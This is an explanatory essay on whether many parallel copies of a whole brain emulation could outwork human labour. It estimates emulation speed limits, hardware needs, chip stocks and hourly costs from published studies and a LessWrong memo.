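# Running many copies of a simulated mind on different problems at once

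## The claim and the quantities it depends on

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer program that models a particular human brain in enough detail to think and act as that person would. One line of argument starts from the fact that such a program, like any other, could run in several places at once. There is probably a limit to how fast a single emulation could run, but anyone with more computers could run more copies and give each its own problem. A large enough group would then get through far more work than human workers do, although no copy would be cleverer than the person it was modeled on. The argument depends on a handful of quantities that one can estimate separately, and some of them look much firmer than others.

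### What an emulation is, and why its skills copy

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes three steps for emulating a brain, which are to scan its structure in fine detail, turn the scans into a software model, and run the model on suitable hardware. A simulation has only some of the original's properties, while an emulation has all the relevant ones, so it behaves like the brain because it has the same internal causes. How much detail is relevant is an open question, and the project fails if finer detail matters at every level. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most answers fell between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell.

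The builders would not need to understand how the brain thinks. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares the process to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without knowing what it is for. Similarly, someone with a good model of each small brain unit and a record of how the units connect could in principle move a mind onto a computer without understanding its larger organisation.

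This is also why skills would survive copying. A contract lawyer's knowledge of contracts is stored in the state of her neurons and their connections, so a file that records that whole state also records the knowledge. Loading the file onto a second machine produces two identical minds, which diverge from then on as their experiences differ. In this discussion, a "copy" means such a second running instance. It can start work immediately, without years of upbringing and law school.

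Nobody has yet built a working human emulation. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, reported that researchers had basic models of nearly all the neurons in a worm and a fruit fly, and of some regions of the mouse brain. It put human emulation a few decades away. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the nearest thing to a human model is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China. It covered 86 billion neurons and ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time, with wiring that the team extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. Both accounts draw on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues.

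The gap that matters most for a workforce of copies is the ability to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, points out that the most advanced simulation of a whole organism, a worm, holds its connection strengths fixed and so cannot learn. A human emulation with fixed connection strengths might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but a copy that spends a month on a problem has to remember what it worked out days earlier. How synapses change over hours and days is among the least understood aspects of the brain.

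Sandberg and Bostrom list several grades of success for emulation, and the argument needs only one of them, an emulation that can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. Whether the emulation is conscious, or is the same person as the original, does not affect how much work it finishes, though it matters a great deal to whether anyone should run it.

### Throughput and latency

Throughput and latency are easy to confuse. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of clock time, while latency is the clock time one piece of work takes from start to end. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of 2014 reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a baker, who could be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Adding a second baker with a second oven doubles the number of cakes per day, but each cake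 still takes an hour.

A more telling example in the notes is searching for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, depending on how much they differ from each other and whether they find a clever way to divide the search.

The difference comes from serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Copies cannot speed up such work, but they help with separable problems, which different workers can tackle at the same time without needing each other's results. According to the notes, a fast mind can therefore do nearly anything a group of comparable total capacity can do, and can also do serial work. The exception in the notes is that a group may contain people with different knowledge and approaches. This advantage is limited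 for copies, since they all start out with the same knowledge and approach.

### The four premises

Given the choice, then, one would normally buy speed before buying copies. The case for copies begins where speed runs out. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. One emulation has a speed ceiling. Beyond some speed-up, more hardware no longer makes it think faster, or does so only at a prohibitive price.
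2. Copying a trained mind is cheap compared with raising and training a person.
3. Hardware exists to run many copies at once.
4. There are enough separable problems to keep the copies busy.

The conclusion is that the group's throughput can far exceed that of human workers, even though each member has only human ability.

Unlike the other premises, the first is not needed for the conclusion, because without a speed ceiling a few extremely fast minds could do the same work and finish each piece sooner. The ceiling explains why extra hardware would go into running more copies, and why the resulting workforce would be much stronger on throughput than on latency. A brain model spread over thousands of processors has to keep moving signals between them, and the LessWrong memo puts the practical limit at only about five times real time. A ceiling that low is not obvious, since Bostrom's book,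 as *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, describes digital minds as having components ten million times faster than neurons.

The second premise is about the cost of acquiring a skill. It doesn't cover the cost of running a copy for an hour of work, which depends on the hardware and could be very high even if copying were free. The third premise depends on how much hardware exists and who can pay for it. The fourth depends on what problems there are in the world to work on, which engineering can't settle.

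### Where the parts come from

The idea of digital researchers who speed up their own hardware goes back at least to 1985, when, according to Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out an argument that Chalmers calls the "speed explosion". If processor speed doubles every two years of design work and human-level machines take over the designing, their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total time approaches four years. Chalmers adds that physical limits would stop this at some point. In a footnote, he mentions that Solomonoff also discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. Solomonoff was therefore already considering both faster minds and more of them in 1985, though as AI systems rather than emulated people.

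Sandberg and Bostrom credit Hanson with the first look at the economic impact of copyable minds. The contract lawyer above is his example, and he expected copying on this scale to push wages down. He also gave an economic reason for running emulations at modest speeds. At first, most of an emulation's colleagues would be ordinary humans, and most physical processes would run at a pace tuned to humans, so a very fast mind would spend much of its time waiting and might not repay the cost of faster hardware. On this view, the sensible speed rises as more of the economy runs on emulations.

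Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, brought the pieces closer together. He uses "digital mind" for any mind that runs as software, whether it began as a human brain or as an AI program. Such a mind could gain from greater serial power, which makes it live through more time per second of clock time. Even a 10% advantage, he notes, adds up to more than an extra month in a year. But computers have lately improved mostly by adding processors that work side by side, and Amdahl's law limits what these can do for a single task. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

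1 / ((1 − f) + f / n).

With f = 0.95, the speedup can't exceed a factor of 20 however many processors are used, because the remaining 5% still has to run in sequence. Sotala replies that extra parallel hardware might still let a mind pursue more trains of thought at once, but he is describing one mind with a larger working memory. He discusses copying separately, comparing the cost of raising an American child to 18, between $216,000 and $252,000, with that of a digital mind, which needs only the hardware to run on.

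Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject its most familiar classification. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is good at tasks that break into parts. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do work that other animals cannot. In these terms, a workforce of copies is a collective superintelligence with a limited gain in speed. It is not a quality superintelligence, at least at first, although Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the others.

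The claim is best seen as a composite of old and well-known parts, because the link between the speed ceiling and the copies is hard to find in these works. Sandberg and Bostrom say that delays between computing nodes strongly limit the speed of an emulation spread over many machines, and elsewhere that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact. Neither passage mentions both speed and copies. The summary of Bostrom's chapter likewise presents speed and collective intelligence side by side as two forms, and lists easy duplication as one of several advantages of software. Sotala's remark about parallel trains of thought comes closest to making the link.

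### A formula for the size of the workforce

The quantities combine in a simple product:

**human-worker equivalents = N × k × (h / 40) × e**

N is the number of copies. The speed-up k is the number of hours a copy lives through in one hour of clock time. Ordinary human speed is k = 1, and the Fudan run would have had k = 1/120 if it had been a working mind. The hours a copy works in each week it lives through are h, and dividing h by 40 compares this with a standard human working week. The useful share e is the value of an average hour of a copy's work relative to an hour of work by a lone human of the same skill.

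If k = 5, h = 100 and e = 1, each copy lives through five weeks in one calendar week and works 100 hours in each, for a total of 500 hours. That is as much as 12.5 people do in a 40-hour week, so 1,000 copies match 12,500 people.

Increasing N does not reduce latency when each step of a task depends on the one before. A problem that would take one person ten years of strictly serial work, say 20,000 hours, takes a copy in the example 40 weeks, and a thousand copies take just as long. The group has 12,500 times the throughput of one worker but finishes a serial task only 12.5 times faster.

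The number of copies, N, also depends on their speed, k. Running a copy five times faster takes at least five times the computing power, so on a fixed stock of hardware N × k stays roughly constant at best. Five thousand copies at human speed and one thousand at k = 5 give the same total. The faster copies return each answer sooner, and there are fewer of them to coordinate. This is a reason to run copies near their maximum speed before adding more, unless, as Hanson feared, they would spend most of their time waiting for the slower world around them.

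The value of h is partly a choice. A week has 168 hours, so h = 100 leaves 68 for sleep and everything else, which few people could keep up for long. Sotala describes a proposal by Carl Shulman to save a mind while it is rested and motivated, then delete it when it tires and start again from the saved state. That would raise h, but the restarted copy would lose whatever it had learned since the save, which would lower e on long problems.

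The most disputed assumption is e = 1, which means that an hour of the thousandth copy's work is worth as much as an hour of the first's. This assumes that no two copies duplicate each other's work, that none waits for an experiment or a colleague, and that the thousandth problem is as valuable as the first. Hanson thought that a large family of copies might do worse in trades that reward creativity, because its members would think too much alike, but that many standard workers might have an advantage in a trade like contract law, particularly in building a reputation. So e need not fall in every trade, and could conceivably rise above 1 in some.

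People disagree most about research. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed that the number of significant scientific advances hardly depends on the number of scientists, and blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, answered that the easy experiments get done first and each later one is harder. Neither gave data in the thread. If the first explanation is right, better organisation might fix the problem, but if the second is right, the thousandth copy will have only hard problems left to work on, however well the work is managed.

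One way to express such losses is with an exponent λ, the parallel penalty. Suppose that N workers achieve only as much as N^λ workers whose efforts added up fully. Then e = N^(λ − 1). With λ = 1, nothing is lost and the thousand copies in the example still equal 12,500 people. With λ = 0.5, e falls to about 0.03 and the same copies on the same hardware equal roughly 400 people.

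## Engineering estimates of how fast one simulated brain can run

Estimates of how fast a single emulation could run differ by a factor of about 200,000. The LessWrong memo on whole brain emulation estimates roughly five times human speed for a brain model spread over thousands of today's graphics processors (GPUs). Hanson estimates a million times human speed or more for circuits designed for the task. Sandberg and Bostrom count a program as an emulation even if it runs at a different speed from the original brain, so the definition doesn't determine either figure. Both depend on assumptions about hardware, some of which can now be checked against timed runs of simplified brain models.

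### Why extra processors stop helping

The neurons in a brain all work at the same time. A computer imitates this by advancing through time in small steps. In each step, every processor computes the new state of its neurons. Some of those neurons fire, sending a short electrical pulse, or spike, to thousands of others. Many of the receiving neurons are on other processors, so the processors have to exchange spikes before any of them can start the next step.

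Doubling the number of processors halves the neurons each one simulates and the computing it does per step. But messages take just as long to cross the network, and there are usually more of them. Each step takes less real time as processors are added, until exchanging messages takes up the whole step. Processors added beyond that point wait for messages and don't speed up the simulation.

A common choice is a step of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, which makes 10,000 steps per simulated second. At speed-up k, each step then has to finish within

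100 / k microseconds

of clock time, where a microsecond is a millionth of a second. That is 100 microseconds at human speed, 10 at k = 10, and 1 at k = 100. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, a review of hardware for brain simulation, compare this with the delays of InfiniBand, a type of network that links the machines in a supercomputer. An older version takes about 5 microseconds to deliver a message and a modern one about 0.5. At k = 100, a single message on the modern network uses up half of the step.

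Bandwidth, the amount of data the network can carry per second, can also limit speed. A commenter in an online debate about emulation illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose one machine can just run a brain in real time, using all 10 of its units of computing power but only 1 of its 10 units of bandwidth. Running the brain twice as fast takes two machines, each of which needs the whole brain's signals at twice the rate, so total traffic rises to 4 units. Three machines need 9 units, and the commenter concluded that adding more would bring no gain. That is true if all the machines share one 10-unit link, but if each has its own, the same reasoning allows about ten machines.

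Another participant in the debate objected that signals travel slowly through the brain. If each processor simulates a small cube of brain tissue, it mostly needs data from the processors simulating neighboring cubes. A signal traveling 10 cm at 10 meters per second takes 10 milliseconds, or 100 simulation steps, so processors at opposite ends of the brain don't need each other's latest results at every step. The first commenter agreed that this would help, but noted that smaller cubes have more surface area relative to their volume, so dividing the brain more finely still increases the traffic between cubes relative to the computing inside them.

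### An estimate for 20,000 GPUs

A reader can reproduce the calculation behind the memo's limit of five times real time. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, an aggregator's summary of the memo, lists the author as the LessWrong user djbinder. In a note at the top of the memo, djbinder says that the ideas are their own but that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 helped with the writing and produced most of the appendices. The speed estimate is in the main text but takes several of its numbers from those appendices.

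The calculation uses a fairly detailed neuron model, which divides each cell into five compartments and tracks the electrical currents in them. According to the memo, the data files behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* put the work for one such neuron at 3.45 million arithmetic operations per second of brain time. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to about 3 × 10^13 operations per step. The simulation runs on 20,000 GPUs of the H100 type, because it takes about that many to hold the state of all the connections in memory, and each GPU looks after 4.3 million neurons. An H100 can do about 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second at reduced precision, so the computing time per step is

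3 × 10^13 / (20,000 × 1.3 × 10^14) ≈ 11 microseconds.

At k = 5, a step can last at most 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds after updating the neurons to handle synapses and pass messages. At k = 10, the whole step has to fit into 10 microseconds, and updating the neurons alone takes longer than that. Even with instant communication, these 20,000 GPUs could not get much beyond k = 9.

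Synapses add little to this sum, although a brain has about 2,000 of them for every neuron. A program that updated every synapse at every step would spend 98% of its computation on them. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so in nearly all of those updates the synapse has received no spike. djbinder therefore assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

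djbinder's starting figure of 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second agrees with the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, who expect a detailed model of the human brain to need an exascale computer, one that does at least 10^18 operations per second, to run in real time. They name memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized brains. The savings that bring the machine down to 20,000 GPUs are djbinder's own estimates. One of them comes from deleting many of the weakest synapses, which according to the memo nobody has validated for models of this kind. The memo also acknowledges that no published benchmark measures how fast spikes can be delivered among so many GPUs.

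The limit of five also depends on the chosen number of GPUs. Without deleting synapses, the model would need about 40,000 GPUs to fit in memory. Each GPU would then hold half as many neurons and need only about 6 microseconds to compute each step, making k = 10 theoretically possible. With 10,000 GPUs, the lowest number djbinder considers, computing each step would take about 23 microseconds, and even k = 5 would be impossible.

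The level of detail matters even more, because a detailed neuron model takes roughly 100 times as much computing as a simple one, according to the memo. If simple neurons were good enough, the 11 microseconds would shrink to about 0.1, and the network would account for nearly all of the limit.

Even k = 5 looks optimistic. The estimate of 11 microseconds is based on every GPU working at its peak rate, which real programs seldom reach. There is also a fixed delay each time a program starts a new batch of work on a GPU. Senk and colleagues cite a measured minimum of 2.5 microseconds per batch on one machine, and GeNN, a widely used simulation program, starts four batches per step. That adds 10 microseconds, for a total of 21 before the GPU sends any message, but k = 5 allows only 20. Newer hardware or software that merges the batches might reduce this delay.

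### How fast simulations have run

The Fudan University simulation is the closest thing to a test at human scale. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), the team's own paper, reports three speeds. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. Secondary accounts, which date the simulation to 2024, give only the slowest speed, about 1/120 of real time. For a brain at normal levels of activity, 1/65 is a better comparison than the usual 1/120.

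The run used 14,012 GPUs, each simulating about 6 million neurons on average, close to the 4.3 million in djbinder's design. The team judged 1-millisecond steps accurate enough, although they are ten times longer than djbinder's. At the lowest firing rate, each step took about 65 milliseconds of real time. djbinder's emulation at k = 5 would have to finish a step in 20 microseconds, over 3,000 times faster, and with more complicated neurons. The Fudan GPUs were older and had only 16 GB of memory each, compared with 80 GB for an H100, but newer chips alone are unlikely to provide that much speedup.

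Lu and colleagues blame the limited bandwidth of memory and communication for much of what they had to leave out. Their cortical neurons had about 1,000 incoming connections each, whereas real ones can have 10,000. They also left out the delays as signals cross synapses and the changes in connection strength that underlie learning. Because the brain's neurons and connections are spread unevenly, some GPUs had far more messages to handle than others. The team's method for assigning neurons to GPUs cut the heaviest traffic by up to about half.

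Much smaller models already run faster than real time. Many groups have simulated one benchmark, a model of the circuit beneath one square millimeter of cortical surface, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. When researchers proposed it in 2014, one second of brain time took several minutes to simulate. The table shows how speeds have improved since then, using results collected by Senk and colleagues. It also includes the Fudan run for comparison. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task.

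| Model | Neurons | Hardware | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale model, 7 spikes per second | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | 1/65 |
| Human-scale model, 30 spikes per second | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | 1/119 |
| Cortical circuit, 2018 | about 100,000 | 12 server computers | 1/2.5 |
| Cortical circuit, 2022 | about 100,000 | 2 server computers | 1.9 |
| Cortical circuit, 2022 | about 100,000 | 345 FPGAs | 4 |
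| Cortical circuit, 2023 | about 100,000 | 1 GPU | 3.7 |
| Cortical circuit, 2023 | about 100,000 | 35 FPGAs | 20 |

The run at 20 times real time needed custom communication between the chips, because ordinary server software takes too long to pass messages between machines at that speed. Extrapolating from past progress, Senk and colleagues think that specialised digital hardware could plausibly reach 100 times real time on this circuit, while conventional processors will struggle to reach even 10 times without better algorithms.

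It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a whole brain, because the circuit has less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's neurons and its connections are all local. Senk and colleagues also discuss a larger model that joins 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, which still runs far slower than real time. The benchmark needs no learning, so a program can pass it without storing a separate strength for each synapse, but an emulation that had to remember its work would be slower.

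The single-GPU simulation ran at 3.7 times real time, taking about 27 microseconds per step for 100,000 simple neurons. djbinder expects an H100 to compute a step for 4.3 million detailed neurons in 11 microseconds. The comparison is imperfect because a circuit this small doesn't use a large GPU's full capacity, and fixed delays take up part of each step. Still, existing software would have to become far more efficient before a machine of 20,000 GPUs could reach k = 5.

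Spreading the model over more GPUs makes communication a problem again. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons, whether the machines use GPUs or ordinary processors. Such work often aims for larger networks rather than faster ones, but an emulation would need to be both large and fast.

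### Hanson's million-fold estimate

In *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson starts with two estimates of what electronic circuits can do in principle, one for how fast signals travel and one for how fast a circuit could work out when a neuron fires.

Nerve fibers carry signals at 0.5 to 120 meters per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delay were the only limit, a brain-sized machine could run an emulation faster than a biological brain by that factor, and a smaller machine could run it proportionally faster still.

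Hanson notes that a real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest circuits known when he wrote could switch in one and a half trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 switching cycles to compute one firing of a neuron, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson finds this believable because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles. He adds that the practical speed could be lower if energy and cooling are too expensive to make such fast circuits worth using.

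For 20 milliseconds of brain time, Hanson allows 10,000 cycles of 1.5 trillionths of a second each, or 15 billionths of a second in total. On djbinder's machine at k = 5, the same stretch takes 200 steps of 20 microseconds each, or 4 milliseconds. A GPU cycle lasts roughly a billionth of a second (the Fudan GPUs ran at 1.1 billion cycles per second), so 4 milliseconds is about 4 million cycles. Hanson therefore assumes 400 times fewer cycles, each about 670 times shorter. Together, these factors give about 270,000, which accounts for the whole gap between the two estimates.

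The shorter cycle is the more doubtful assumption. Hanson uses the switching time of the fastest circuits, but a working processor's cycle has to be long enough for a signal to pass through many switches in a row and the wires between them. Shortening the cycle also tends to produce more heat.

The smaller number of cycles looks reasonable if each neuron has its own hardware. The detailed neuron model in djbinder's calculation needs about 69,000 operations per 20 milliseconds of brain time, so a circuit would have to do about seven operations per cycle, which is modest for parallel hardware. A GPU in djbinder's design takes so many more cycles because it has to simulate 4.3 million neurons and then wait for the other GPUs. Hanson's version is difficult because it needs so much hardware. Running 86 billion of these neurons a million times faster than real time would take as much computing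 as about 2.3 billion H100s at their peak rate.

BrainScaleS, a research system at Heidelberg University, gives some support to the idea of purpose-built circuits. Each simulated neuron has its own analog circuit, whose voltages behave like those of a real cell, so the system doesn't need to calculate the neuron's state step by step. According to Senk and colleagues, it runs 10,000 times faster than real time. It uses a single chip the size of a silicon wafer, and at present only a reduced version of the 100,000-neuron circuit fits on it. Very fast artificial neurons are therefore possible, but nobody has solved the problem of connecting a brain's worth of them at that speed.

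Energy use is also a serious problem for the million-fold figure. In the 35-FPGA run, each spike arriving at a synapse used about 48 billionths of a joule. A brain with 170 trillion synapses and neurons that fire once a second would have 1.7 × 10^14 of these events per second. At the same energy per event, an emulation would draw about 8 megawatts at human speed and 8 terawatts at a million times that speed, about as much as 8,000 large power stations produce. Senk and colleagues estimate that a real brain uses between 19 and 760 quadrillionths of a joule per event. Hardware that efficient would draw only 3 to 130 megawatts at a million times human speed. The power needed for Hanson's estimate could therefore be manageable, but only with hardware far closer to the brain's efficiency than any in these tests.

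### Physical and economic ceilings

The speed limit in the first premise can be physical or economic. It is physical if no amount of spending would make a given kind of machine faster, and economic if going faster is possible but costs too much to be worthwhile.

The physical limit on speed depends heavily on the size of the machine. If the processors fill a hall 100 meters across, a signal traveling at half the speed of light needs about 0.67 microseconds to cross it. If signals have to cross the hall in every 0.1-millisecond step, k cannot exceed about 150. A program that exploited the brain's own delays could run faster. The fastest nerve fibers take about 1.25 milliseconds to carry a signal along the 15 cm length of a brain, and an emulation in the hall could match that delay at speeds up to about k = 1,900. In a machine the size of a brain, the same reasoning allows a k of more than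 a million. djbinder's remark that beyond k = 100 there is no room for computation, however many GPUs one adds, therefore applies to GPUs on present networks, not to every possible machine.

Hanson calls the economic ceiling the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. An hour of thought costs about the same at any speed up to that point, but more at higher speeds.

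A simple extension of djbinder's calculation shows where that might happen. Suppose that a step on n GPUs takes a computing time that shrinks as n grows, plus a fixed time L for communication and other delays:

step time = (11.4 microseconds × 20,000 / n) + L

The fixed term L corresponds to the serial part in Amdahl's law. The table compares two values of L. With L = 8.6 microseconds, 20,000 GPUs run at exactly k = 5. The other value, 0.5 microseconds, is the delay of one message on a modern network. The cost columns show the price of an hour of thought relative to its price on 20,000 GPUs with the same L.

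| GPUs | k, L = 8.6 | Cost, L = 8.6 | k, L = 0.5 | Cost, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 7 | 1.4 | 16 | 1.04 |
| 200,000 | 10 | 4.9 | 61 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 11.6 | No limit | 200 | No limit |

With the longer delay, ten times as many GPUs only double the speed, and each hour of thought costs almost five times as much. Most buyers would stop well before that and buy more copies instead. With the shorter delay, speeds of around 60 cost modestly more. The 0.5-microsecond figure covers only a single message, so real delays for thousands of machines that exchange spikes are probably well above it, but engineers have strong reasons to reduce them.

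Running an emulation slowly also wastes hardware. At human speed, djbinder's 20,000 GPUs would spend about 11 microseconds of every 100 computing the neurons and sit idle for most of the rest. The owner could not use fewer GPUs, because the brain's connections have to stay in memory at any speed. One copy therefore needs the same machine at k = 1 as at k = 5, and djbinder estimates that this machine would cost about $40,000 per hour of clock time. The earlier rule that N × k stays roughly constant on a fixed stock of hardware does not hold below the economic ceiling, because slowing the copies down would not free hardware for more of them. An owner would thus normally run each copy close to the ceiling.

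Networked GPUs could probably run one mind at no more than a few times to a few dozen times human speed, so an owner with a large budget would soon have to run more copies instead. If Hanson's circuits could be built and powered, one mind could experience a century in under an hour, and there would be much less need for copies on tasks that consist only of thinking. Early emulations would more likely resemble the GPU case, because researchers would still be changing the neuron model, and a circuit built around one model is hard to adapt to another.

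## How many copies the hardware can carry, and what an hour of their work costs

The number of copies, N, can be no larger than the available hardware divided by what one emulation needs. By the LessWrong memo's estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, and an hour of their work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's work. Both figures depend on how much detail a brain model needs. A much simpler model could raise the number of copies and lower the hourly cost, each by a factor of more than a thousand.

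### Hardware for one copy

The memo estimates that each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, based on how much memory it takes up. In the memo's detailed brain model, the data for one synapse, such as its strength and the neuron it leads to, take up 16 bytes. The data for 170 trillion synapses therefore take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which would fill 34,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. djbinder then adjusts the total step by step.

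| Brain model | Memory (petabytes) | H100s that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model without long-term learning | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| Plus the extra data for learning | 5 | 62,500 |
| Same, with most synapse data at half the precision | 3.5 | 44,000 |
| Same, without many of the weakest synapses | 2 | 25,000 |
| Same, without far more of the weak synapses | 1 | 12,500 |

The memo rounds the last three results to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000, so its central figure is about a fifth lower than the unrounded result. According to the memo, the data for learning may also need full precision. In that case the third row would be 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 GPUs.

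At human speed, the arithmetic would take only about 5,000 H100s. An owner would therefore buy most of the GPUs for their memory, and cheaper memory would lower the price of an emulation more than faster chips would.

### Copies on the world's AI chips

The memo assumes a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, based on AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast projects that the stock will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million. At 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, 40 million could run 2,000 emulations. AI companies would be unlikely to give up all their chips, so djbinder also calculates that 1% of them could run 20 emulations.

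The assumed stock agrees well with newer estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI expects computing capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring 16 million to between 32 and 48 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 16 million would become about 42 million by the end of 2026, enough for 2,100 emulations.

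Converting chips to H100-equivalents introduces more error than counting them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on peak 8-bit operations per second and ignores memory. It counts Google's TPUv7 chip as 2.3 H100s, but the chip could replace that many in an emulation only if it had at least 184 gigabytes of memory. The 8-bit figures also reflect circuits built to multiply large tables of numbers, which a brain simulation can't use, according to the memo.

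A single company could run far fewer copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. With those chips, OpenAI could run 87 emulations and Anthropic 60 if each stopped all its other work, which for OpenAI includes serving around a billion users.

The copy in the earlier example, which runs at k = 5 and works 100 hours in each week it lives through, does the work of 12.5 people. Twenty such copies would match 250 people, and 2,000 would match 25,000, about the staff of one large company. With a brain model this detailed, the hardware of 2026 could not run enough copies to far outproduce human workers, even if no copy wasted an hour.

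More chips will help, but slowly compared with what the claim requires. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an Epoch AI projection of about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. If each were equivalent to one H100, they could run 10,000 emulations, which would match 125,000 people.

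### The price of an hour

The memo's $40,000 per hour of clock time is the rent for 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each. A person-hour therefore costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at the memo's limit of k = 5. djbinder compares this with about $200 an hour for a senior knowledge worker.

The memo leaves out several things that would raise the cost. An hour of work costs $8,000 only if a copy works during every hour it lives through. A copy that works 100 hours of a 168-hour week still occupies its GPUs during the other 68, which raises the cost of a working hour to about $13,400. Epoch AI also reports that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in 2026.

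Scanning the brain adds a one-time cost, which the memo estimates at about $4 billion for a set of microscopes that could scan a human brain in a year. Twenty copies at k = 5 would work 520,000 hours in a year, so recovering that cost within the year would add about $7,700 to each hour of work. With 2,000 copies, it would add only about $77, and later scans could use the same microscopes. The scan therefore adds little to the hourly cost of a large workforce, but the cost of running each copy does not fall as copies are added.

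Cheaper hardware could eventually close the gap. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, an hourly cost of $8,000 would fall to $200 in about 14 years, around 2040, and a cost of $40,000 would take about 20 years, until around 2046. Schons's optimistic estimate for a first human brain emulation is the late 2040s. The memo's cost comparison therefore applies to a hypothetical copy today, and by the time a real one existed, running it might cost about as much as hiring a person. This assumes that memory gets cheaper as quickly as computing and that chips keep improving at the same rate for two decades, neither of which is certain.

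### If a brain needs less computing

All of these prices assume the memo's detailed brain model, but a simpler one might be enough. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He most trusts the method based on the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. He considers 10^15 operations per second more likely than not to be enough, finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that a brain's abilities require more than 10^21.

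An H100 does about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second at full precision. At $2 per GPU-hour, Carlsmith's figures translate as follows.

| Operations per second | H100s | Cost per hour at human speed | Copies on 40 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.15 | $0.30 | 270 million |
| 10^15 | 15 | $30 | 2.7 million |
| 6.7 × 10^15 | 100 | $200 | 400,000 |
| 10^17 | 1,500 | $3,000 | 27,000 |
| The memo's model, sized by memory | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |

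An emulation would cost as much as a $200 worker if it needed 6.7 × 10^15 operations per second, which is well inside Carlsmith's plausible range. At his central figure, it would cost less than a sixth as much.

These prices leave out memory. Carlsmith deliberately assumes that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth to use all its processing power, and he warns against reading his numbers as a specification for a real machine. But fifteen H100s hold only 1.2 terabytes, or about one bit for every 18 synapses in a brain. A model that stored a strength for each synapse would not fit, even at one bit per synapse.

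If one byte per synapse were enough instead, the model would fill the memory of about 2,100 H100s and cost about $4,250 per clock hour. If it also needed only 10^15 operations per second at human speed, its GPUs would have computing power to spare, and it would break even with the $200 worker at about k = 21. Whether it could run that fast would depend on the network between the GPUs.

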